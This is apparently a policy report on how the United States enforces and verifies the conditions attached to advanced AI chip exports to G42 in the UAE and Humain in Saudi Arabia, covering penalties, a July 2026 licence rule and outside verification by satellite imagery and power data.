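The Entity List is a harsher penalty. Exporters need a licence to send a listed company any item subject to the EAR that its entry covers, and BIS generally applies a presumption of denial. If BIS listed G42, the company could lose access to much more than AI chips, and its American partners at Stargate UAE would have to rethink the project. The threat of a listing is therefore a strong deterrent to serious diversion, but BIS is unlikely to list a company over a late report. BIS has also used the list less since the approvals. It added 142 entities in 2025 but, according to Warren's letter, none between 9 October of that year and late July 2026.

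### The maximum fine

Under the Export Control Reform Act, the maximum civil fine for a violation is twice the value of the unlawful transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip manufacturing equipment, paid the maximum in February 2026. In 2021 and 2022 it had sent machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to a Chinese company on the Entity List, without a licence. The shipments were worth about $126 million:

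2 × $126 million = $252 million

The penalty against Applied Materials was the second-largest BIS had ever imposed. The company also agreed to several audits of its export compliance programme, and the employees responsible for the shipments no longer work there.

The same calculation for one of the Gulf purchases, at the estimated price of $1 billion, gives a much larger figure:

2 × $1 billion = $2 billion

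The $2 billion maximum is about six times the $324 million in civil and criminal penalties that BIS counted for all of 2025. But it would be possible only if the whole purchase were unlawful, for instance because the buyer had lied to get the licence. If a company diverted 1,000 chips worth about $29 million, the maximum for that transaction would be about $57 million. Among diversions, the fixed amount of $374,000 would apply only to those of six chips or fewer. It might also apply to a false or missing report, which has no obvious sale value.

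Peters told Congress that these limits were "not enough to punish and deter bad actors" and offered to work with lawmakers to raise them. Fines are also slow. The Inspector General found that BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case, and Applied Materials paid its fine about four years after its shipments. A company that misused GB300s in 2026 might not pay until about 2030, when the chips would probably be several generations old.

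### Collecting from a state-backed buyer

BIS can usually collect a penalty from an American exporter. The company has bank accounts, property and managers in the United States, where a court can reach them. It also needs BIS's permission for future exports, so it has a strong reason to settle even if it thinks it could win in court. Bosch, a German company, was in a similar position because it does a lot of business in the United States.

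G42 and Humain have their headquarters, their main data centers and most of their leaders in the Gulf. BIS could fine either company, but BIS could not count on a judge in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh to enforce the fine, because courts generally do not enforce another country's penalties. Humain might also claim sovereign immunity, since Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns it. That claim could fail, because American law makes an exception for the commercial activities of foreign states, which probably include buying chips. Even so, it would give Humain another way to delay payment.

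The companies' investments in the United States could make penalties easier to collect. Humain is building data centers there, and G42 has promised to build as much there as it does in the UAE. If the companies own these assets directly, the US government could try to seize them to cover an unpaid penalty. If subsidiaries or joint ventures own them, the government would first have to show that the law lets it take the property for the parent company's debt.

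A fine might not deter either company much, even if it paid. Applied Materials has to explain a $252 million loss to its shareholders, while Humain's owner is a sovereign wealth fund that can cover the cost if the government considers the project important. For G42, the maximum fine of $2 billion would be less than 7 percent of the planned cost of Stargate UAE's first phase.

Prosecutors can also charge individuals who break the rules wilfully. In March 2026 they charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers made by the American company Super Micro to China through companies in Southeast Asia. One was a co-founder of Super Micro. Each faces up to 20 years in prison if convicted. An American salesperson who helped a Gulf buyer divert chips would face the same risk. An executive in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh could avoid trial by staying there, unless the local government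 handed them over. A request for a senior executive would become a diplomatic matter, because the UAE's national security adviser chairs G42 and the Saudi crown prince chairs Humain.

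## How the July 2026 rule changed the position of G42 but not Humain

Since 10 July 2026, American companies have been able to send G42 advanced AI chips without a licence, while Humain's suppliers still need one. BIS made this change in a final rule that covers only the UAE. Unlike the licences of November 2025, the rule is public.

### A better country group, with the chip control kept

The rule moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, which includes NATO members and other allies. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the UAE is the only country in A:5 outside the multilateral regimes in which governments coordinate their export controls.

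On its own, the move would have freed almost every buyer in the UAE from the licence requirement for chips, because BIS was generally not enforcing it in A:5 countries. But BIS kept the requirement for the UAE. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* describes it as the same requirement that applied when the country was in D:4. A sale is exempt only if the ultimate consignee (the final recipient of the shipment) and all end users are on a new list of approved entities, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR.

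The law firm Baker McKenzie points out that, to keep the requirement, BIS amended the regulation for less powerful chips but, for the most powerful, only explained its position in the rule's preamble. BIS did not have to amend the regulation for the most powerful chips because the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement was still in the regulations.

The remote access rule of November 2026 removed that worldwide requirement. BIS does not mention the UAE in its summary of the rule, and Morrison Foerster does not list G42's approval among the main changes, so G42's exemption probably continues. It is less clear from the two summaries how the requirement now applies to Emirati companies not on the list.

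### Who may receive chips without a licence

The Federal Register text sorts recipients in the UAE as follows.

| Recipient in the UAE | Licence needed for advanced chips? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Excludes state-owned companies and government contractors |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | No expiry date |
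| MGX, an Emirati company with ties to G42's chairman | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies | Yes | They may ask BIS to add them to the list |

The American companies got more than G42 did because they can also use License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which allows exports of many sensitive goods to approved recipients without individual licences. BIS gives thermal imaging cameras for data centers as an example. Steptoe notes that G42 and Core42 may not use STA, so G42 can receive the chips without a licence but may need one for the cameras.

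Each American company's approval covers its subsidiaries, but G42's entry names only one subsidiary, G42 Cloud Technology. Core42 has its own entry. An exporter therefore cannot assume that the exemption covers every company in the G42 group.

A company that wants to join the list sends BIS a request. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The procedure does not mention the Defense Department.

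### The government's reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the rule mainly by the UAE's military partnership with the United States. Its announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), cites the country's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. It also cites the UAE's commitment to prevent the diversion and misuse of American technology.

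For the chips, BIS relied on the AI framework that the two governments signed in May 2025. The UAE had reaffirmed its promise under the framework to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. BIS also wrote in the Federal Register that the UAE is the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, has more than $1 trillion invested in the United States and runs its own export control system. BIS also wanted to allow the Gulf exports without holding back data center construction in the United States.

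TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Sheikh Tahnoun, G42's chairman, approached the White House directly after the Iran war began. BIS does not mention such an approach.

The rule also includes no assessment of how well G42 had complied with the November 2025 conditions. There was little compliance to assess, because G42's first chips under that approval had probably arrived only about two months earlier. The rule is therefore evidence that the administration had confidence in the UAE as a partner, but not that G42 had met the conditions.

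Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has argued that the change will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Senator Warren objected to the rule on the day BIS announced it.

### One sale before and after the rule

Suppose an American server maker wants to sell 10,000 GB300s to G42. The table compares a sale in early 2026 with the same sale after the rule took effect.

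| | Before 10 July 2026 | From 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | The server maker, to BIS | Nobody |
| Who reviews the sale | BIS and other departments | The server maker itself |
| Limit on quantity | The equivalent of 35,000 GB300s in total | None in the rule |
| Conditions | Whatever BIS writes into the licence | None specific to G42 |
| Records | Application, licence, export filing, the seller's files and any reports the licence requires | Export filing and the seller's files |

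The change in the second row removes a check within the government. Under a 1995 executive order, the Defense, State and Energy departments may review any licence application to BIS and appeal its decision. Officials who distrusted G42 could use this process to oppose a sale or ask for stricter conditions. A former Commerce official told Freifeld there would no longer be room for such debate within the administration.

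The server maker now has to confirm that G42 and any other end user are on the list. It also has to check the intended use, because approval does not override the controls in Part 744 of the EAR. Since November 2026, these have included the control on large rentals to Chinese companies. The July rule lifted some Part 744 restrictions for the UAE, but those concerned missiles and drones.

The requirement that "all end users" be on the list limits G42's transfers of hardware. G42 could apparently transfer servers to Microsoft or the Emirati armed forces without a licence, but not to e&, the state-owned telecoms company. The requirement probably does not cover customers who only rent computing power, since they never receive the chips.

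BIS can still use export filings to learn how many chips leave the United States for G42, since these filings are compulsory for most commercial shipments worth more than $2,500. Exporters must also keep their records for five years. But the government no longer receives a licence application for these sales, in which the exporter would explain in advance who will use the chips and for what. BIS expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year for all kinds of goods going to the UAE, and estimates that this will save exporters $950 in paperwork.

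#### No printed security or reporting duties

The rule does not set a security standard for G42, require it to report on its chips, or give American officials a right to inspect its data centers. It does not mention the Regulated Technology Environment or the common operating picture. The column for G42's address contains only the word "reserved", so the rule does not tie the chips to particular buildings.

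BIS could have attached duties to G42's exemption, but the July rule does not make it conditional on the exporter reporting the sales. In November 2026, BIS required licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand but exempted American companies there on condition that the exporter reports the sales. Licence exception STA also comes with conditions and record-keeping requirements, but they do not apply to G42 because it receives chips without using a licence exception. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) makes the same distinction between the two routes.

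G42 may have a private agreement with the US government to keep its safeguards, and the UAE may have given assurances on G42's behalf under the May 2025 framework. If so, those commitments are now the main source of any duty to report on new chips, and neither government has published them.

### Whether the old conditions still bind the first chips

G42 probably received some chips under the November 2025 approval before the July rule removed the need for a licence. The rule does not address the conditions on those chips, and neither BIS nor G42 has publicly said whether they still apply.

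The best argument that G42's licence conditions have ended is based on § 750.7(i) of the EAR, a general clause on the termination of licence conditions. It applies when items shipped under a licence can later be exported without one. Any conditions that would not apply to a licence-free export then stop binding the exporter and any foreign recipient that agreed to them. Since 10 July, exporters have been able to send G42 the same GB300s without a licence. On this reading, the conditions lapsed that day, although BIS could still punish earlier violations.

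BIS could answer that the licence requirement for GB300s remains. An exporter needs a licence to send one to most companies in the UAE, and the exemption depends on who the buyer is. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes the rule as an "entity-specific approval framework". BIS could argue that a temporary approval for one buyer is too narrow to end conditions on an earlier licence.

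The argument for termination seems stronger, because the clause depends on whether the items can be exported without a licence, and for G42 they can. But termination is not certain. The clause also does not cover what happens if the exemption later expires, so the old conditions might return in April 2027 or might have ended permanently.

Exporters' lawyers have so far focused on shipments. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026) advises companies to check whether they can restructure existing licensed shipments or pending applications to use a license exception. This advice does not settle the status of chips already running in a data center. G42 also cannot use STA, the main exception the rule opened.

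Even if the licence conditions ended, G42 could still have similar duties. A seller may have included the conditions in its sales contract with G42, for example, and § 750.7(i) does not cancel private contracts. G42 would also still need permission to transfer the chips to a company that is not on the list.

If the conditions survive, the secret security and reporting requirements would apply to a server G42 received in May but not to an identical one it received in August. An inspector would need the serial number and delivery record to know which rules applied to a given server. G42 might find it simpler to protect both in the same way, but it would be doing so for the August server by choice or under some other agreement.

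### The expiry on 6 April 2027

The approval of G42 and Core42 ends automatically on 6 April 2027 "absent subsequent notice by BIS". Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* notes that this is 270 days after the rule took effect. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) gives the date as 10 April, but the Federal Register text gives 6 April in both the preamble and the list.

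BIS expects the two companies to "become U.S. companies" by then. If they do not, they will have to apply to keep their approved status. BIS does not define the phrase in the rule. It could mean that G42 has to register a parent company in the United States, move its headquarters there or come under American majority ownership.

Under the note in the regulation, G42's approval expires on 6 April unless BIS gives notice, whoever owns the company. The preamble differs slightly, suggesting that G42 can avoid applying again if it becomes American in time. Because the note is part of the binding text, a change of ownership in March would probably not preserve the approval without some action by BIS.

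If G42 applies instead, BIS has 30 days to decide and 5 more to tell the company. G42 would have to apply by 2 March 2027 to be sure of an answer by the deadline. BIS could also extend the approval by publishing a notice. It could withdraw the approval early just as quickly, because it does not have to consult the public before changing these rules.

Expiry would not by itself require G42 to return or switch off its chips. But its suppliers would again need a licence for each new sale, and BIS could again attach conditions. The deadline therefore restores some of the bargaining power the US government gave up in July.

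### The talks on selling part of G42

Within days of the rule taking effect, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). In early September, people familiar with the matter described G42's exploratory talks with potential investors to raise billions of dollars (财联社, *阿布扎比AI企业G42据悉考虑融资数十亿美元*, 2026).

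Bloomberg then reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. According to TNW, Bloomberg's sources linked these talks directly to the chip deadline. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision, and it told Bloomberg that it does not comment on confidential discussions or potential transactions. Neither a sale nor an extension of the approval had become public by early December 2026.

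Selling a small stake to American investors would probably not be enough. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake already own shares in G42, and BIS still treats it as an Emirati company. Selling a majority stake would fit the phrase "U.S. companies" better, but it would be a large step for a business whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. Setting up a new American company might be easier if BIS accepted it, although the same people in Abu Dhabi could remain in control.

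American ownership would make it easier to collect a fine from G42 or bring its managers to court. But the chips would stay in Abu Dhabi, and local staff would probably still control the doors and administrator accounts.

TNW argues that ownership is attractive because it is the only arrangement that does not need renewal. This is partly right, since the approvals of the eight American companies have no expiry date. But BIS can change the list those companies depend on, so even an American G42 would not have a permanent right to buy chips.

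### Humain still needs licences

The July rule did not change Saudi Arabia's country group or create a list of approved Saudi buyers. Freifeld notes that the kingdom is not in Group A:5. It is still in D:4, so an exporter needs a licence to send GB300s to Humain. The November 2026 rule gave this requirement a firmer legal basis because, as Morrison Foerster explains, it replaced the partly enforced worldwide requirement with the earlier licence requirement for Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

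Humain's American partners also need licences for the advanced chips they use in Saudi Arabia. Amazon, for example, can receive such chips in Abu Dhabi without a licence but needs one for its AI Zone with Humain in Riyadh. The November exemption for American companies does not apply there, because it covers only the five countries to which BIS extended the licence requirement.

BIS has not explained why it upgraded the UAE but not Saudi Arabia. Most of the reasons it gave for the upgrade are specific to the UAE, such as the defence partnership and the May 2025 framework.

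There is no public record of a second chip approval for Humain or of any change to the terms of the first, so the November 2025 conditions presumably still apply to the chips it has received and any others it buys under that approval. Humain's chips never became eligible for export without a licence, so the uncertainty about G42's conditions does not extend to Humain's.

Humain's plans suggest that it will need more licences soon. At about 140 kilowatts per 72-chip server, and without counting cooling, the 84 megawatts that it added to its plans with Nvidia in October 2026 would be enough for:

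84,000 kW ÷ 140 kW × 72 ≈ 43,000 chips

That is more than the allowance of 35,000, even without the 18,000 chips in Humain's first project with Nvidia. Cooling would reduce the number of chips, and some of the capacity could be outside Saudi Arabia. The unnamed American customer due to use 50 of the 84 megawatts might also arrange its own chips and licences. On the same estimate, the 500-megawatt data center that Humain plans with xAI would have enough power for more than seven times the allowance.

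Each new licence would let BIS tighten or relax Humain's conditions, an opportunity that it lacks with G42 while the exemption lasts.

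## Which safeguards people outside the deal can check

People outside the deal can check that a data center exists and is large enough for the chips, but not who rents the chips or whether a few hundred are missing. Some terms are secret, so outsiders don't know what to look for, and others are public but cover conduct that nobody can see from outside the building.

### Who could confirm each safeguard

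| Safeguard | Who could confirm it | Evidence they would use | Question left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 35,000 GB300s per company | BIS; the sellers; researchers, very roughly | Licences and export filings; sales records; images of cooling equipment | How does BIS convert other chips into GB300s? |
| Chips stay where the company declares them | BIS; Nvidia, if the operator uses its software | Serial numbers checked on site; signed replies from the chips | Does anyone outside the companies check regularly? |
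| Guards, entry controls and staff screening | BIS; American partners and tenants; invited visitors, in part | Site visits; staff records; an assessor's certificate | What standard do the licences set? |
| No Huawei equipment | BIS; American partners and tenants; journalists, in part | The equipment itself; purchasing records; contract announcements | Do the licences also exclude other Chinese suppliers? |
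| No forbidden customers | BIS, if it can see the operator's records | Contracts; ownership checks; usage logs | Who is behind each account? |
| Accurate reports to BIS | BIS; congressional committees | The reports, compared with sales and shipping records | Does BIS make that comparison? |
| Inspections | BIS; congressional committees | Officers' trip reports and ratings | Has BIS visited either company? |
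| Penalties | Anyone, once BIS or a court acts in public | Penalty orders; the Entity List; indictments | Has BIS closed a case without announcing it? |

BIS appears in every row except the last, where its own public actions are the evidence. Congressional committees depend on what BIS has collected.

American companies are in a better position than anyone else outside government to check the safeguards. Nvidia and the server makers know what they sold and which parts come back for repair. A tenant such as OpenAI can examine the machines it rents, but not those used by other customers. Microsoft's 2024 agreement gave it the right to audit G42's use of Microsoft technology, according to TNW. Because those rights came with Microsoft's own deal, they may not cover the chips that G42 has bought for itself. All these companies earn money from the Gulf projects, so they have a reason to keep any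 doubts private.

### Estimating a data center's size from above

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outside the building or on its roof. Researchers can therefore estimate a site's computing power from satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how this research group does it. Analysts look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. They then count the cooling units and their fans, and use manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much heat each unit can remove:

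IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

The specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be twice or half the model's estimate. Errors have been smaller where Epoch had another figure to compare with. The model's estimates were 77 to 118 percent of those figures, although Epoch had partly tuned the model on the same data. Epoch expects 80 percent of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

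Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. If Amazon used that design for its AI Zone with Humain, the method would not work there.

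### The published estimate for Stargate UAE

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on 23 November 2026, puts the site's current computing capacity at zero. It projects 200 megawatts in December 2026 and the full gigawatt in early 2028. It names G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user.

The zero does not come from counting chips. Epoch's latest high-resolution image, from 16 November 2025, shows two partly complete buildings. To predict when they would open, Epoch compared them with a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, and judged them to be three to six months behind it but progressing faster. Epoch lists the type of cooling as unknown, so the 200-megawatt figure cannot come from its cooling model and probably reflects the partners' announced plans.

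The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the delivery that the UAE's ambassador announced in May 2026. According to TNW, G42's chief executive had said in January that the first chips would bring the initial 200 megawatts online. But in September, Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues reported in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that Khazna, the site's developer, was still promising those 200 megawatts for the fourth quarter. G42 may have stored the chips, spent months installing them, or put them in another data center. The public evidence doesn't show which.

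No one has published a comparable estimate for a Humain site. That is weak evidence about Humain's progress, because Epoch's database covers only 96 sites and an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30 to 79 percent). Epoch warns that it may miss many sites under 100 megawatts, and a site that small could hold 35,000 GB300s.

#### How the war limits the images

The war with Iran has made new satellite images harder to get. In March 2026 the American companies Planet Labs and Vantor restricted access to their images of the Middle East, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. Epoch uses images from Vantor, among other firms. In April Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to withhold images of the conflict region indefinitely (Al-Monitor, 2026). Planet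 restored its service in July, according to the headline of SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), but in late November Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reported that the government had asked companies to limit such images out of concern for American troops.

Two sources told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. The US government therefore has more reason to restrict images of this site than of most others. The government asks the companies to prove that the chips are secure, but a different part of it has reduced the evidence that outsiders could use to check.

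Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites remain an alternative. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, notes that the *Washington Post* used them to check 109 pictures of war damage that Iranian media had published. Sentinel-2 images are sharp enough to show cleared land and new buildings, but too coarse for Epoch to count the fans on a cooling unit, which requires a resolution of about 30 centimetres.

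The Emirati plan to spread the campus over several sites would make estimates even harder, especially if some are underground. Officials are considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, suggests detecting underground facilities by their noise, their electromagnetic emissions or the vibration of their fans and compressors. An outsider would probably need instruments near the site, which the Emirati authorities are unlikely to allow.

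### A worked example: do 35,000 chips fit?

The partners plan to use GB300 systems at Stargate UAE, so an outsider can compare G42's allowance with the space there. Nvidia puts 72 of the chips in each rack, the cabinet that holds the servers, so the allowance would fill about 486 racks. ServerSimply's *Inside Supermicro GB300 NVL72*, a reseller's guide, cites the server maker's brochure for a power draw of 132 to 140 kilowatts per rack. At the higher figure, which matches TrendForce's estimate, the racks would draw about 68 megawatts before cooling.

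A rough figure from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, supports this result. At about 500,000 chips per gigawatt of computing, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts.

The building must also power other computing equipment and the cooling. Epoch multiplies the racks' power by 1.14 to account for the other equipment. It bases that factor on the earlier GB200 rack, but Lockwood notes that the GB300 rack uses the same power and liquid-cooling infrastructure. Epoch then multiplies the result by 1.2 to 1.4, depending on the operator, to account for cooling and power losses at peak.

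The calculation assumes that Commerce counted individual chips, but Commerce did not define its unit. "GB300" can also mean a "superchip", which combines two of these chips with a general-purpose processor. If Commerce counted superchips, every number doubles. Epoch finds that industry sources usually count individual chips.

| Step | 35,000 individual chips | 35,000 superchips |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 486 | 972 |
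| Power for the racks | 68 MW | 136 MW |
| With other computing equipment | 78 MW | 155 MW |
| With cooling and power losses | 93–109 MW | 186–217 MW |

On the first reading, the chips G42 is allowed to buy would need 39 percent of the site's 200-megawatt first stage if the 200 megawatts covers only IT power, as Epoch assumes, or 47 to 54 percent if it also covers cooling. The site is large enough either way. On the second reading, the chips could need all of the first stage's power or slightly more.

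This test can expose a declaration of more chips at a building than it can cool. If G42 or Humain declared all 35,000 chips at a building with cooling for only 20 megawatts, most of them would have to be switched off or somewhere else. *Humain kicks off two 100MW AI campuses in Saudi Arabia* (Subramani, 2025) reported that Humain was building sites in Riyadh and Dammam, each starting with 100 megawatts. Either site could hold most or all of the company's allowance if Commerce counted individual chips.

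But Humain's first chips arrived in December 2025, months before those sites were due to open in the second quarter of 2026. The company wanted to run them within days, so it probably put them in an older data center, where a researcher watching only the new buildings would have missed them.

#### What the calculation cannot show

Outsiders can learn little about one buyer's chips from the size of a building. If the first 200 megawatts are all IT power, the same arithmetic shows they could run about 90,000 GB300s, more than two and a half times G42's original allowance. Some of those chips could belong to American partners, and since July 2026 G42 has been able to buy more without a licence. All of them could share the same cooling. A visitor inside the building would also struggle to identify the chips. In Lockwood's photograph of a GB300 rack beside a GB200 rack, the two look the same.

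Outsiders also cannot tell from cooling equipment who the customer is. Epoch acknowledges that it sometimes does not know who uses a site or how much of it they use.

Small losses would disappear within the error of the estimate. Suppose that a researcher used the cooling units to estimate that a building held exactly 35,000 chips. With an error factor of 1.4, the true number could easily be anywhere from:

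35,000 ÷ 1.4 = 25,000 to 35,000 × 1.4 = 49,000

Removing 1,000 chips would take out about 14 racks and reduce power demand by 2 megawatts. The cooling units would still be there, so the next satellite image would look the same.

Finding the missing chips at their new location would be no easier. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that small data centers have no distinctive pattern of power use, because large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses also use electricity around the clock. A smuggler could also rent space in an existing data center. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends tracking the chips themselves from the factory onward instead of searching for suspicious buildings. The treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on inspectors to confirm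 what is inside even the large sites that satellites can find.

### Electricity use

A power company knows how much electricity a data center uses, but outsiders usually see only national totals. According to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026), the Abu Dhabi campus at full size could use power equal to a quarter of current Emirati demand, which would be impossible to hide in the country's statistics. G42's first 35,000 chips would add only about half a percent to demand, even with cooling, and hot weather or a new factory could easily cause an increase of that size.

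In Saudi Arabia, the chips would be easier to notice if someone published separate figures for data centers. Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues at KAPSARC, a Saudi energy research center, count 58 data centers with a combined IT capacity of 290.5 megawatts in 2024. Humain's allowance would need 78 megawatts, more than a quarter of that capacity. But Amazon, Microsoft and others are also expanding in the kingdom, so a rise in the total would not show how much Humain had added.

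*Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) reports that a satellite instrument detected pollution from the gas turbines that supply Colossus 2, an American data center with about 770,000 chips. The instrument covers the contiguous United States, not the Gulf. The method also needs a power plant that mainly serves the data center, so it would not work for a data center that draws its electricity from the grid.

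An electricity meter at the site would be more useful, but its readings would need careful interpretation. Epoch AI finds that data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity because of maintenance and idle time. Nvidia also designed the GB300 rack to smooth sudden changes in power demand, partly through a feature called "GPU burn" that uses power when the workload drops. A short period of high demand therefore does not prove that a customer was using the chips, although months of it would be hard to explain in the same way.

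### Announcements, trade records, rankings, certificates and court cases

The companies announce milestones more readily than numbers. Humain reported its first shipment without giving a quantity, and in September 2026 it told Fattah and colleagues that its plans were on track. Its chief executive has said the company holds more than 200 plots of land across Saudi Arabia, according to DIGITIMES. Holding land in so many places helps protect the service from attacks and cable failures, but it leaves outsiders with many places to watch.

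Public trade statistics could show a jump in computer exports to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. But they combine many companies' shipments under broad product categories, so they cannot distinguish G42's servers from Microsoft's.

Supercomputer rankings such as the TOP500 list are even less useful. Operators choose whether to submit a machine, and many companies leave their AI clusters out, so a company's absence from the list would not show that it lacks computing power. A listing could confirm that a company had at least a certain amount of computing power, but it would not identify the machine's customers.

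A security certificate can be good evidence if an independent assessor has tested the controls. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for G42 Cloud Technology LLC* is weaker evidence because it shows a questionnaire of yes-or-no answers about the company's security and no independent audit. The listing dates from November 2020, five years before the approval. G42 could give outsiders much better evidence by publishing an assessor's report on its Regulated Technology Environment, with the sensitive details removed.

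Court cases and BIS penalty orders can be very detailed because officials have to describe what went wrong. But they cover only violations that the government found and decided to pursue, and they often appear years later. The cases involving Super Micro's servers and Applied Materials show how American officials pursue violations, but they are not evidence for or against G42 or Humain.

### What publishing the terms would solve

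Some of the secret terms would be fairly easy to check if BIS published them. If a licence names the buildings that may hold the chips, a researcher could use satellite images to see whether those buildings were finished when the chips arrived. Without the list, the researcher can see a half-built hall but cannot know whether the chips were supposed to go there. If a licence requires an outside security assessment every year, journalists could ask the company who did the last assessment and when.

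Anyone can read the remote access rule, which limits how much computing power a data center may provide to a Chinese company without a licence. But outsiders can't see the rentals themselves, which are arranged in contracts and recorded in computer logs, and publishing more rules would not change that. The 35,000-chip ceiling is also hard to check, because Commerce published the number but not how the chips are counted, and the chips are indoors.

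In January 2026, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute called for Commerce to publish the security and reporting requirements. He argued mainly on commercial grounds that chip makers and data center operators would then know what they had to build, and that all trusted partners would work to the same standard. Publication would also let outsiders compare G42's terms with Humain's and judge whether G42's own controls meet the company's terms.

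For conduct that outsiders cannot see, BIS or an independent auditor would have to publish results as well as rules. A short annual statement could give the number of chips counted at each company, the date of the last inspection and the number of unexplained discrepancies. It would not need to name customers or reveal the date of the next inspection. The public would still have to trust whoever counted the chips, but Congress could compare the statement with the confidential reports and ask about any differences.

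## How Congress and analysts judged enforceability

Members of Congress have mostly asked the administration why it approved the Gulf chip sales, rather than whether it can enforce the conditions. Analysts have examined enforcement more closely, but without being able to read the terms. Much of the sharpest criticism came after July 2026 and concerns the rule that exempted G42 from the licence requirement, not the November 2025 conditions.

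### What Congress asked

The first objections came six months before the approvals. On 19 May 2025, days after President Trump visited the Gulf, eight Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren and the party's Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio (Senate Democrats 2025). They warned that China's military could gain access to Saudi and Emirati data centers and train models there for use against American troops. They noted that both countries had worked with Huawei and held exercises with the Chinese military. They also expected the sales to leave American start-ups short of chips.

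The senators asked Lutnick and Rubio to reconsider, and wanted any deal to include "important guardrails" on human rights and on re-export to Russia and China, but they did not propose specific ones. According to The Cipher Brief, the White House announced that the Emirati government had promised strict steps against diversion and controls on access to the technology. Neither side yet had any licence conditions to discuss, so the senators were judging the sales in principle.

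#### The request to the inspector general

In February 2026, House Oversight Democrats (2026) published a letter in which 15 House members asked Commerce's acting inspector general, Duane Townsend, to investigate the UAE approvals. They wrote it 11 days after the Wall Street Journal reported that G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun, had bought a stake in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The eight requests cover three subjects:

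- **Motive:** whether the stake influenced the decision to start approving licences, and whether that decision came from the White House or from Commerce.
- **Analysis:** whether BIS assessed the risks beforehand, had a clear licensing policy, consulted career staff, and heard objections from other agencies.
- **Procedure:** who initiated, reviewed and approved the licences, and whether the State, Defense and Energy departments received the applications in time.

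According to the letter, Trump decided in May 2025 to approve the export of 500,000 chips. That number came from reports of a preliminary agreement, and the only approval known for G42 at the time of the letter was for 35,000 chips. A review of the licences would still cover the November decision, but none of the letter's eight requests covers what conditions BIS imposed or how it would detect a violation. The inspector general does not appear to have published any findings.

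#### The February 2026 hearing

Two weeks later, a member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked Jacob Helberg of the State Department how to keep American chips in the UAE out of China's hands. Helberg replied that when Washington raises concerns about a transaction involving China, "the UAE has worked to address those concerns". According to Combs, he added that such concerns apply to the "vast majority of US partners", including Canada.

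Helberg was defending the UAE's record, and he also praised G42's planned common operating picture. But in the answers Combs quotes, Helberg did not name a transaction or explain how the UAE had dealt with it. He also relied on Emirati cooperation, which helps while it lasts but is not a power to compel G42.

#### Warren's seven questions

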